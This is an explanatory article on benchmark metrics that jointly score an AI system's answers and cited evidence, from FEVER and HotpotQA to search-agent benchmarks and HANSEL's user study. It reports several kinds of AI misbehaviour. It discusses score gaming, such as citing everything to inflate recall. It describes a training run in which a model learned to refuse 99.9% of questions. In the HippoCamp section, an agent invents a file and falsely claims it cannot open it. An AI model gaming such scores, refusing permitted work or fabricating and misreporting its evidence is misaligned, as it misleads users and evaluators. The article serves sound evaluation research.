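Suppose a system answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and presents complete evidence for 60% of the questions. These two averages don't show how many questions have both a correct answer and complete evidence. If every question with a wrong answer has complete evidence, only 50% of questions have both. If none of them does, 60% have both. In general, if A is the share of correct answers and E the share with complete evidence, the share with both is at least A + E − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of A and E.

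The possible overlap between exact answers and exact evidence often spans a wider range when the scores are lower. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) reports that the first baseline on HotpotQA got 44.4% of answers and 22.0% of evidence sets exactly right. Given those averages, both could have been exactly right on anywhere from 0% to 22.0% of questions. The actual figure was 11.6%, so about a quarter of the exact answers came with exact evidence. A joint score captures this overlap because it grades the answer and evidence together on each question before averaging.

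### The FEVER score

FEVER asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. A system earns a point for a claim only if its label is right and, for a supported or refuted claim, it also returns at least one complete set of reference evidence:

FEVER score = claims with the right label and any required evidence / all claims

Requiring correct evidence as well as the right label can lower a system's score substantially. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* reports that the baseline in the 2018 competition chose the right label for 48.8% of claims, but its FEVER score, which requires both, was 27.5%. The winning team's score fell much less, from 68.2% for labels alone to 64.2% for both.

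The score doesn't penalise unnecessary evidence, although the scoring software reads only the first five sentences. The team in second place had 22% evidence precision and 83% recall. The team with the best evidence F1 finished fourth, with 92% precision but only 50% recall.

A third of the test claims had the label "Not enough info", which required no evidence. A program that always gave this answer would have scored 33.3%, higher than nine of the 24 entries in the results table. A later version of the competition required evidence for this label too.

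Mistakes in the reference evidence also matter more in a joint score, because a system can lose the whole point if the reference is missing one evidence set. After the competition, volunteers re-examined 618 claims on which at least one system had lost the point. They found 308 more evidence sets, and 87 claims labelled "not enough info" for which Wikipedia did contain enough evidence. The 618 claims weren't a random sample, so the error rate across the whole test set was probably lower.

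### HotpotQA's joint precision, recall and F1

HotpotQA gives partial credit. For each question, it calculates precision and recall for the words of the answer and again for the supporting sentences. Yang and colleagues then multiply them:

- Joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
- Joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
- Joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

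The benchmark averages each score over all questions. Its joint exact match is stricter, giving 1 only if the answer and the set of sentences are both exactly right.

The table applies these scores to the net income example, assuming a perfect answer and {A, B} as the reference evidence.

| Evidence cited | Joint precision | Joint recall | Joint F1 | Joint exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
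| {A, B, C, D} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| {B} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Joint F1 gives {A, B, C, D} and {B} the same score, although a reader can verify the answer only from the first. {A, C} scores lowest because HotpotQA has only one reference set for each question.

The choice among these scores can also change which system ranks first. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) compares four early systems. One led on joint F1 (52.5), and another led narrowly on joint exact match (22.8). A third had the best joint recall (62.1) but came last on joint precision and joint exact match.

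Some papers calculate joint F1 differently. *Compiled Memory* (2026) multiplies answer F1 by evidence F1. If an answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and its evidence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, that product is 0.44, while HotpotQA's joint F1 is 0.5. The difference is small, but scores from the two formulas aren't directly comparable.

### CiteVQA: citing a region of a page

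Ma and colleagues published CiteVQA in May 2026. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, of which 451 are in English and 260 in Chinese. The PDFs average 40.6 pages. A model must answer each question and draw a box around every paragraph, table or image that supports its answer. About half the questions involve one document and the rest involve several.

#### How the pipeline made the questions

The researchers started with more than 100 million PDFs, mostly from the public web archive Common Crawl, and used models to select a varied set. The rest of the pipeline is also automatic:

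1. A parser divides each page into elements such as paragraphs and tables.
2. An AI agent collects related elements from different pages or documents into an evidence package.
3. A model writes a question and answer from the package, following templates based on real questions.
4. Another model tries to answer from the package alone. The pipeline discards the question if it fails.
5. Qwen3-VL-235B tries to answer without any documents. The pipeline discards the question if it succeeds.
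6. A model answers again with each element masked in turn. If masking an element makes the answer wrong, that element is crucial evidence.

The pipeline also discards questions for which no single element is crucial. The remaining questions average 2.57 evidence elements, of which about 1.6 are crucial.

As in DocAttriBench, masking one element at a time can miss a fact that appears twice. In a package of A, B and C, only A would be crucial, so a system that cited A alone would have perfect recall without establishing the 20%.

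Experts reviewed 200 questions and gave the evidence an average score of 4.91 out of 5. This score suggests that the marked elements are usually relevant, but doesn't show whether other elements would have worked equally well.

#### The joint score

Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) combines three measures:

- The answer grade, from 0 to 5, is a judge model's comparison of the answer with the reference answer.
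- Relevance, also from 0 to 5, is the judge's view of how well the cited regions support the answer.
- Recall is the share of crucial elements that the model's boxes match. A box matches an element if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover together.

SAA = 1 if answer grade ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6); otherwise 0

The table shows eight of the 20 models. Answer grades and relevance are averages, rescaled to 100.

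| Model | Answer grade | Relevance | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 83.6 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 54.9 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 35.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 25.0 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 65.0 | 14.7 | 1.6 | 11.1 |
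| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 61.2 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest answer grade of the 20 models but came third on SAA. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, but its SAA was less than a quarter of Gemini's.

Subtracting SAA from the answer grade doesn't give the share of questions with a right answer but wrong evidence, because the answer grade includes partial credit. The researchers' breakdown of failures is a better guide. In 35% to 52% of failures, depending on the model, the answer was right but the model cited the wrong page or element. In another 1% to 5%, the model found roughly the right region but drew an imprecise box. In the rest, the answer itself was inadequate. If GPT-5.4 fits these ranges, it gave an adequate answer with failing evidence on about 15% to 23% of questions, not the 28% found by subtracting its SAA of 59.0 from its answer grade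 of 87.1.

#### How a joint score can exceed recall

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's SAA of 76.0 is higher than its recall of 66.0, which would be impossible if SAA required every crucial element. One reason is SAA's threshold, which can give a model a full point for finding two of three crucial elements, while the same result adds 0.67 to the recall total.

The other reason is that a model can pass on relevance instead of recall. In one example, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly calculated a change in a material's energy gap. Its recall was 0.5, below the threshold, but the judge gave its evidence a 4 for relevance, so it passed. This route is useful because it can credit valid evidence that the pipeline didn't mark as crucial.

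It also makes the result depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4's average recall of 31.0 means at most 52% of questions could have reached the 0.6 threshold, so at least 7% of all questions passed on relevance alone. By the same calculation, at least three quarters of Qwen3.5-9B's passes came from the judge.

That model's SAA of 17.7 on questions with several documents, only one of them relevant, looks doubtful because its boxes covered just 6.2% of the crucial pages. Either many other pages support the answers or the judge is too lenient.

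The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which is also the best open model in the table. In a test on 200 samples, its average grades were close to those of human experts, with no significant difference. But SAA depends on individual grades, which can differ even when the averages match. The judge was also instructed that most good answers should get 3 or 4 for relevance, and the pass mark falls between those two grades.

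#### Image resolution

Part of the gap between closed and open models may come from their inputs. Gemini models received the original PDFs and GPT models received full-resolution images, but most open models received smaller images. When the researchers halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer grade fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Resolution can't explain everything, though, since Qwen3.6-Plus received full-resolution images and still scored only 17.5.

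### FinRCA-Bench: four levels instead of one score

*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, August 2026) reports separate results for the answer and its evidence. In each of its 2,250 invented cases, a system must find out why a company's payment records don't agree, or recognise that nothing is wrong. The evidence is spread over 14 tables of invoices, payments, bank transactions and other records. A program created each fault, so the records needed to establish its cause are known.

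The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol when a retriever followed the recorded links between transactions.

| Level | What it asks | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome | Is the diagnosis right? | 72.44% | 439 |
| 2. Access | Did the retriever supply all the required records? | 36.38% | 437 |
| 3. Sufficiency | Does the evidence the model returned meet the strict requirements? | 5.72% | 437 |
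| 4. Semantic support | Do the cited records support the explanation? | Not measured | – |

Ghawate warns that the levels' percentages aren't directly comparable because they use different denominators and measure different things. The denominators differ by only two cases, so the difference in what is measured matters more. Level 2 grades the retriever, while Level 3 grades what the model selected to return. The strict requirements also go beyond a list of records. For example, the system may have to establish that a payment is missing from the bank's records.

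Retrieval caused much of the fall to 5.72%. The retrieved records met the strict requirements in only 18.31% of cases. The model never cited a record it hadn't received, so 18.31% should be its ceiling.

The four levels don't show how often the diagnosis and evidence were both right, but other figures in the paper do. The model made 318 correct diagnoses, and its evidence was wrong or incomplete in 311 of them, so both were right in seven cases (1.6%). The model returned sufficient evidence in 5.72% of cases, which is 25. If both counts use the same requirements, 18 of those 25 had sufficient evidence without the right diagnosis. Ghawate has published the predictions, so other researchers can check this.

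The evidence requirements may also be too strict. In 254 cases, the model answered correctly although the retriever hadn't supplied all the required evidence. The model might have taken a shortcut, or the missing records might have been redundant. Ghawate says the experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so the 5.72% depends on the benchmark's definition of sufficient evidence.

A conventional machine-learning classifier got 95.44% of diagnoses right, far more than the language model, but it returned no evidence. It would therefore rank first on answer correctness and score zero on any joint measure that requires evidence.

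### Gates, products and weighted averages

A gate, such as the FEVER score, awards a point only if the answer and the evidence both pass. A product rule multiplies the two scores for each question, and a weighted average weights them and adds them. These rules can rank the same systems differently.

Take ten invented questions that each need two passages, like the net income question:

- **Cautious** answers six questions correctly and cites both passages each time. It declines to answer the other four.
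- **Mixed** answers eight correctly. It cites both passages for five of these and one passage for three. Its other two answers are wrong and have no relevant evidence.
- **Hasty** answers all ten correctly but cites only one passage each time.

An answer scores 1 or 0 for correctness, and its evidence scores 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on the share of needed passages the answer cites. The combined score is the average of the two.

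| System | Correct answers | Average evidence score | Gate | Product | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 60% | **60%** | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 80% | 65% | 50% | **65%** | 72.5% |
| Hasty | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | **75%** |

Each system wins under one rule, and the gate and the weighted average rank them in opposite orders. The gate best fits a reader who needs to verify answers, because Hasty never provides enough evidence to do so. The product and the average better reflect how close each system came, which helps a developer measure gradual progress.

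The ranking also depends on each rule's weights and thresholds. Hasty leads the weighted average when evidence has less than about 57% of the weight, and Mixed leads above that. Cautious never leads, whatever the weighting. Lowering the gate's evidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would raise Hasty from 0% to 100% and put it first. Similarly, with CiteVQA's threshold of 0.6, an answer fails the recall test if it misses one of two crucial elements but passes if it misses one of three.

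### What each rule encourages

A developer can raise a joint score without making the evidence more useful. If the evidence part measures only recall, the easiest way is to cite everything. On CiteVQA, a model that drew a box around every element in the documents would have perfect recall and would pass whenever its answer was good enough. The relevance judge is supposed to mark down surplus material, but a model with high enough recall meets the evidence requirement whatever the judge's score. Ma and colleagues calculate precision separately and don't include it in SAA. HotpotQA's joint F1 does penalise surplus citations, and FEVER's five-sentence limit restricts their number.

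Measuring only precision encourages citing too little evidence, because citing {B} alone would get full marks. Support scores have the same weakness, since an answer can pass by saying little. CiteVQA guards against this by requiring an answer to include all the key points to get a grade of 4.

Leaving unanswered questions out of the score rewards abstaining. Cautious would then get 100% under all three rules. Counting every question removes that advantage, but it also treats an honest "I don't know" like a wrong answer. A benchmark can give credit for abstaining when the sources are insufficient, but this requires labels that identify those questions, and FEVER's were sometimes wrong.

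Weighted averages let a system neglect one half of the task, as Hasty does, and give credit for good evidence attached to a wrong answer. Multiplying the two scores removes that credit, but a system can still get half a point on every question without citing enough evidence to establish an answer.

### Evidence scores as training rewards

These incentives matter more when developers train a system on the score, because training is a search for ways to raise it. *Compiled Memory* describes a method for improving the instructions given to a language agent. An early version learned only from how answers were derived and left out the evidence. On HotpotQA, its answer F1 rose but its evidence F1 fell. The next version was told to extract lessons about both, and not to count a better answer with worse evidence as an improvement.

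SelfCite used removal tests as its reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) uses a judge model instead. The method trains search agents, which look for information over several steps before answering. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so agents aren't penalized for guessing. The method therefore adds a reward for abstaining and another for good citations.

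#### Rewarding an agent for abstaining

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The basic reward for abstaining depends on the question:

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

Here, p is the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly, measured before this training, and γ is a setting the researchers call courage. If p is 0.3 and γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.7, more than the 0.3 the agent can expect from answering. If γ is 0.2 instead, abstaining earns only 0.21, so answering is better. The method also lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

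When a model had no prior training in search, a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. This was probably because abstaining always earned the reward, while searching usually failed at first.

#### Rewarding coverage and penalising redundancy

The citation judge receives a list of the facts needed for the answer and counts how many the cited passages cover. It also rates how many citations are redundant or irrelevant, and this rating becomes a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. For the net income question, {A, B} and {A, C} would each cover both facts without a penalty, because the judge looks for facts rather than particular passages. {A, B, C} would also cover both facts, but one of its three citations is redundant, so its penalty would be 0.5.

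The agent makes 16 attempts at each question, and the method combines the scores for each attempt:

total = 2 × answer reward + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy penalty

It first converts each part to the number of standard deviations the attempt is above or below the average for that question, then takes a weighted sum. Good citations can therefore outweigh a wrong answer. For example, an attempt one standard deviation below average on the answer and one above on coverage still has a positive total if its redundancy is average. Zhang and colleagues want this feedback because a reward of 0 for a wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the evidence or failed to reason from it.

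#### What the method gained

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks. The table shows average results for the version that first learned to search from a stronger model's examples. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
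| Adjusted to the question (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

For every 1,000 questions, the agent gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. The researchers also calculate the harmonic mean of precision and the share of all questions answered correctly, as in F1. This score rose from 55.6% to 58.5%.

The comparison varies the reward for abstaining, so it doesn't show what the citation reward contributed. The agent became less likely to give a wrong answer, but the main results don't measure citations, so they can't show whether its right answers had better evidence.

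## Scoring evidence gathered by search agents

Most of the systems described so far received their passages from a single search. A search agent uses what it reads to choose its next query, and it may meet far more text than the model can hold at once, so it has to discard some of it along the way. This leaves three sets of evidence:

- **Evidence met** is everything the agent retrieved or opened.
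- **Evidence kept** is what the model still has when it writes the answer.
- **Evidence shown** is what the agent presents to the reader.

Suppose an agent works on the net income question. It opens G, an index of the company's filings that contains no figures, and follows its links to A, B, C and D. It keeps A, C and D but cites only C.

| Set | Contents | Complete? | Score over many questions |
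|---|---|---|---|
| Met | {A, B, C, D, G} | Yes | Share of questions with complete evidence met |
| Kept | {A, C, D} | Yes | Share of questions with complete evidence kept |
| Shown | {C} | No | Share with complete evidence shown, and the precision of what is shown |

A low first score means the search failed. If the first score is high and the second is low, the agent found the evidence but lost it. In the example, the agent kept enough to prove its answer but failed to cite A.

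Precision matters most for the last set, the evidence shown to the reader, because useless pages don't help the reader. An agent can't know which pages are useful before it opens them, so penalising every useless page it encountered would penalise exploration. Comparing the sets is also a mechanical check, because anything shown that the agent never encountered must be invented or recalled from memory.

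G led the agent to the answer, but a reader doesn't need it to verify the 20%. For some claims, though, the evidence must include how the agent searched. If an agent names the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, the listing proves the price but not that nothing cheaper exists. The reader also needs to see the location, filters and sort order the agent used.

### Evidence lost between the search and the verdict

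*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two sets on 293 claims: 100 from FEVER; 93 from FEVER 2.0, which were written to defeat fact-checking systems; and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, which are based on Wikipedia, came with a store of 20.8 million passages. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection of archived web pages.

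The researchers compared a single search, which used the claim as its query, with an agent that chose up to six searches and decided which passages to keep. Both procedures passed at most eight passages to the same judge, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, which also controlled the agent.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with assessable evidence | 66 | 62 | 99 |
| Single search: complete evidence met | 54 | 57 | 9 |
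| Single search: complete evidence kept | 54 | 55 | 6 |
| Agent: complete evidence met | 48 | 50 | 9 |
| Agent: complete evidence kept | 43 | 42 | 4 |
| Single search: accuracy on all claims | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Agent: accuracy on all claims | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

The agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim, versus about one for the single search, yet it found complete evidence no more often and lost more of what it found. The AVeriTeC counts should be read separately. Evidence there counts as complete if the system reached every web page the annotators cited, even if it missed the relevant text on the page. Only 39 of the 99 claims had all their cited pages in the collection, so no system could score higher than 39.

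The agent kept less of the reference evidence than the single search did, but it was not clearly less accurate. It was more accurate on two datasets and less accurate on the third, and all three differences were within the margin of error. When the researchers reran the single search with the same settings, its accuracy was 66.0%, 51.6% and 38.0%, so variation between runs could explain most of the gaps. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent kept complete evidence for 48% of the claims that had any, compared with 63% for the single search, but its accuracy was 1.5 points lower (54.2% compared with 55.7%).

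On the new claims, the agent did worse when Wikipedia had enough evidence to decide the claim and better when the correct label was "not enough information", which may explain why accuracy held up. A system that loses evidence will probably abstain more often, and abstaining is correct when the label is "not enough information". The agent may also have kept copies that the annotators had missed.

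#### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the claims against tiny stores that held only annotated evidence. The single search then retrieved complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, but the final verdict was still wrong for 56 of them. In 33 of these cases, the system answered "not enough information" although the annotators had found that the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

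The judge model itself abstained in only 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, it reached a verdict that a validation rule overturned. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system had the sentence that refutes this, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage.

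Other rules failed because they were badly designed. One required extra proof for claims that report someone's words, and it detected such claims by looking for verbs such as "declared". It mistook the noun in "35% of revenue goes to states" for one of these verbs and treated the claim as a quotation. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%. An evaluation that recorded only the final verdict would have attributed all 33 abstentions to the model.

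The study's main comparison used one small model, and the researchers had already used the 293 claims while developing the system. The losses may therefore differ in other agents, but the counting method would work for any agent that records what it retrieved and kept.

### WebDetective: finding evidence and using it

Some questions make the search easier by describing the route to the answer. *Demystifying Deep Search*, by Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives the example "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", where an agent only has to follow the steps. The paper's benchmark, WebDetective, instead uses questions such as who Kane Cornes's father is, so the agent has to find a route itself.

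Each of the 200 questions comes with a controlled copy of Wikipedia. The researchers removed the direct link between the starting page and the answer, then found the shortest remaining route. They also masked names so that an agent can find each page on the route only from the page before it. In one question, Kane's page leads to his brother Chad, Chad's to his stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's to her husband Graham. The researchers kept a question only if a strong model answered it correctly from all the facts on the route and failed when any one was missing. People then checked the remaining questions.

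The log shows which pages the agent opened, but the main measure, knowledge sufficiency, is broader than evidence met. An agent passes in any of these ways:

- It opened every page on the route.
- It opened some of them, and the model could supply the missing facts from memory when asked about each one separately.
- It took another route, and a judge model could answer correctly from the pages it opened.

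Comparing sufficiency with the share of correct answers separates how well a model finds evidence from how well it uses it. The table shows six of the 25 models, all from 2025 and now superseded. The last column combines how often a model declined to answer when it lacked the information with how often its refusals were justified.

| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Correct answers | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
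| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5% | 21.5% | 6.6% |
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 24.0% | 23.6% |

GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge but failed to answer correctly on at least 28.5% of questions, and Qwen3-235B did the same on at least 51%. More searching would not have helped with those questions. Most models also guessed when they lacked the information. The highest refusal F1 was 54%, from a small model that answered only 13.5% of questions correctly.

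A further test found that clutter from its own search made GPT-5 fail on about a third of the questions for which it had sufficient knowledge. It could answer these from a clean copy of the evidence but not from its full search history, which included irrelevant pages and failed attempts. Pruning may therefore help an agent as well as its reader. Surplus evidence did little harm to the verdicts in MiniVer-V, but those models saw about 28 short units instead of the record of a long search.

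Song and colleagues used these results to design an agent that stores each piece of evidence under a number and checks every claim against the stored evidence before answering. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, the share of correct answers rose from 20% to 25%, while sufficiency stayed at 61.5%. The gain therefore seems to come from better use of the evidence, though it is only ten questions.

The sufficiency measure also has weaknesses. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B answered more questions correctly than it had the knowledge to answer, so for at least 8% of all questions, it either guessed correctly or had knowledge that the measure missed. The route also doesn't always prove the answer, so an agent could follow all of it, answer correctly and still give the reader incomplete evidence. For example, the three facts about Kane's family strongly suggest the answer but don't prove it, because half-brothers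 can have different fathers.

### HippoCamp: evidence in personal files

An agent that searches someone's computer faces a different problem, because the files belong to one person and many look alike. *HippoCamp*, by Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), has 581 questions about more than 2,000 files, including documents, photographs, videos and voice memos. It combines real people's files into three invented users: a student, a legal executive and a financial analyst.

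Factual questions are about something recorded in the files, such as which class some lecture notes came from. Profiling questions are about habits or plans, and their answers may depend on small clues in many files. Annotators linked each answer to a reference set of files. They tried to keep the annotations minimal, but that is weaker than testing whether each file is necessary. The benchmark scores the agent's files by F1 and recall against this set, and GPT-4o judges the answer separately.

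| System | Factual: file F1 | Factual: correct | Profiling: file F1 | Profiling: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with Qwen3-30B | 43.1% | 28.5% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Search-R1 | 41.0% | 25.3% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| Standard retrieval, one search | 30.0% | 30.2% | 18.4% | 26.7% |
| Terminal agent with GPT-5.2 | 24.6% | 48.2% | 11.1% | 30.0% |
| ChatGPT agent mode | 35.3% | 62.8% | 21.0% | 48.3% |

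On factual questions, the systems with the best file scores were among the worst at answering. ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching, was better than ChatGPT's agent mode at finding relevant files but gave fewer than half as many correct answers. The profiling scores are less certain, because nearly all the scores for individual users are multiples of 5%, which implies about 20 questions per user.

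Yang and colleagues suggest that a system whose accuracy exceeds its file F1 is relying on what the model learned in training. The comparison alone can't show this, since only F1 gives partial credit. But the GPT-5.2 agent's average F1 of 24.6% on factual questions means it had exactly the right files for at most 24.6% of them, so it answered at least 23.6% correctly without exactly the right files.

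Memory could explain at most some of these cases. A model might remember Walmart's 2017 annual report, which is among the files, but it can't have learned a private person's class schedule. Other files may have contained the same fact, or the agent may have used a file without reporting it. ChatGPT's agent mode often left out file references, and the researchers had to run it again. The file score therefore seems to depend partly on how well a system reports its evidence, as well as on how well it searches.

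One profiling question shows errors that a file score alone would not explain. It asks what the user usually does each week for their health:

- Standard retrieval returned Walmart's annual report, probably because it mentions health.
- The GPT-5.2 agent invented a health journal and then claimed that it couldn't open the file.
- ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records but described the routine of the user's pet.

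Comparing the files the agent presented with the files it encountered during its search would catch the invented journal. The pet's records would pass that check, so someone would have to read them to notice the mistake.

### SAFE: checking each step

A search agent's early mistake may affect everything it does afterwards. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and the agent confuses the director with the producer. Every later page can be genuine and accurately cited but will be about the wrong person, and the answer will still be correct if both were born in the same city.

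*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) aims to catch such mistakes as they happen. The model must write its reasoning in steps, each a single fact relating two things, such as "the film – directed by – Ines" and "Ines – born in – Porto". After each step, a second model checks whether the supplied passages support it. If they don't, the checker explains the error and suggests a correction, and the first model tries again, up to three times.

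The researchers tested five small and medium-sized models on 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA. The passages always included the reference evidence, so the test measured how well models use evidence rather than how well they find it. SAFE raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the better of no checking and asking the model to check itself. Self-checking lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.2%, which suggests that a model often can't detect mistakes it has just made.

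#### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Kwon and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ishii and colleagues, which found that models reached a "non-trivial portion" of their correct answers through invalid steps. The 8.8-point gain can't provide a better estimate because it is a net change in the number of correct answers, which doesn't show how many were already being reached through invalid steps.

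They used a model to extract facts from each benchmark question's reference passages and looked for an unbroken chain from the question to the answer. They found no such chain for 3.1% of the validation questions in HotpotQA, 7.2% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 14.2% in MuSiQue. In one case, the chain needed a fact about the Piedmont region of Virginia, but the passage described the Piedmont of North Carolina.

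These rates may be too high, because the researchers found that their pipeline had also rejected some valid questions. They still help explain the earlier MuSiQue result, in which Gemini labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of supposedly answerable questions. If only about 14% have a gap in their chain, gaps explain at most about a quarter of those labels, and most of the rest probably reflect Gemini's strictness. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different standards.

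An earlier version of the paper, *An LLM-as-Verifier Framework for Evidence-Grounded Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), describes a test closer to the work of a search agent. The researchers removed one reference passage from each of 300 questions and trained the checker to detect the gap and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% with the passage missing and 85.8% after the search.

As in earlier tests with missing facts, many answers (here nearly half) were correct without a passage that the benchmark marks as needed. Checking the steps would help show which of these answers relied on memory, because no passage would support a remembered fact.

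The method has the same limits as other judgements of support when used as a score. Only a removal test could show that the answer depended on the steps the model wrote.

### HANSEL: people checking an agent's work

Most of an agent's full record is useless for checking its answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records of agents carrying out tasks on real websites, with 1,177 steps across 497 page visits. Two researchers marked the steps a person would need to trace or verify the answer, including search queries and filters. Only 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages qualified.

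HANSEL uses GPT-5.4 to pick out these pages and highlight the relevant parts, which the paper calls snippets. It then reopens each page in the state the agent saw, with the same filters and search terms, so the user can inspect and change it.

| What HANSEL selected | Number selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 227 | 0.802 | 0.863 |
| Snippets | 532 | 0.838 | Not measured |

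HANSEL therefore missed about 29 of the 211 pages that people had marked. Of the 532 snippets, 446 were visible on the page and relevant to the agent's answer, a precision of 0.838. Some of the others were the model's own reasoning, misidentified as text on the page. The precision doesn't measure support, because a snippet can be valid without proving the answer. The researchers also didn't use removal tests, so the selection is a judgement about what the agent relied on.

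#### Faster, but not clearly more accurate

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that listed source links. Both interfaces also offered the agent's full record. Half of the agents' answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the answer they believed was correct.

| | HANSEL | Ordinary interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the submitted answer was right | 130.4 seconds | 167.7 seconds |
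| Right answers overall | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Right answers when the agent was right | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Right answers when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

People were clearly faster with HANSEL and reported less effort. The difference in accuracy was only four answers out of 56 and could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't show that HANSEL improves accuracy, but it is too small to rule out a useful improvement.

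Showing the state of a page can make some mistakes obvious. In one task, the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The listing it cited was real, but the search box on the reopened page showed the wrong location, and a user could correct it there. An empty display can also help users notice missing evidence. When one agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from what it called domain knowledge, there was no page to show, so a user would see that the answer had no visible evidence.

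The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of the 28 trials where the agent had been wrong. Their average confidence across all trials was more than a point higher than with the ordinary interface. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right. In half of the trials that ended with a right answer, people never left HANSEL's interface, compared with 2 of 42 for the ordinary one. Staying in the interface saves time when the selection of pages is complete, but someone who looks only at those pages is unlikely to notice one that HANSEL missed.

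The participants also knew that researchers were watching and had asked them for correct answers, so they may have checked more carefully than people do at home. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking the steps most likely to be wrong, or asking users to inspect particular evidence before they accept an answer. Either change would probably reduce the time saved.
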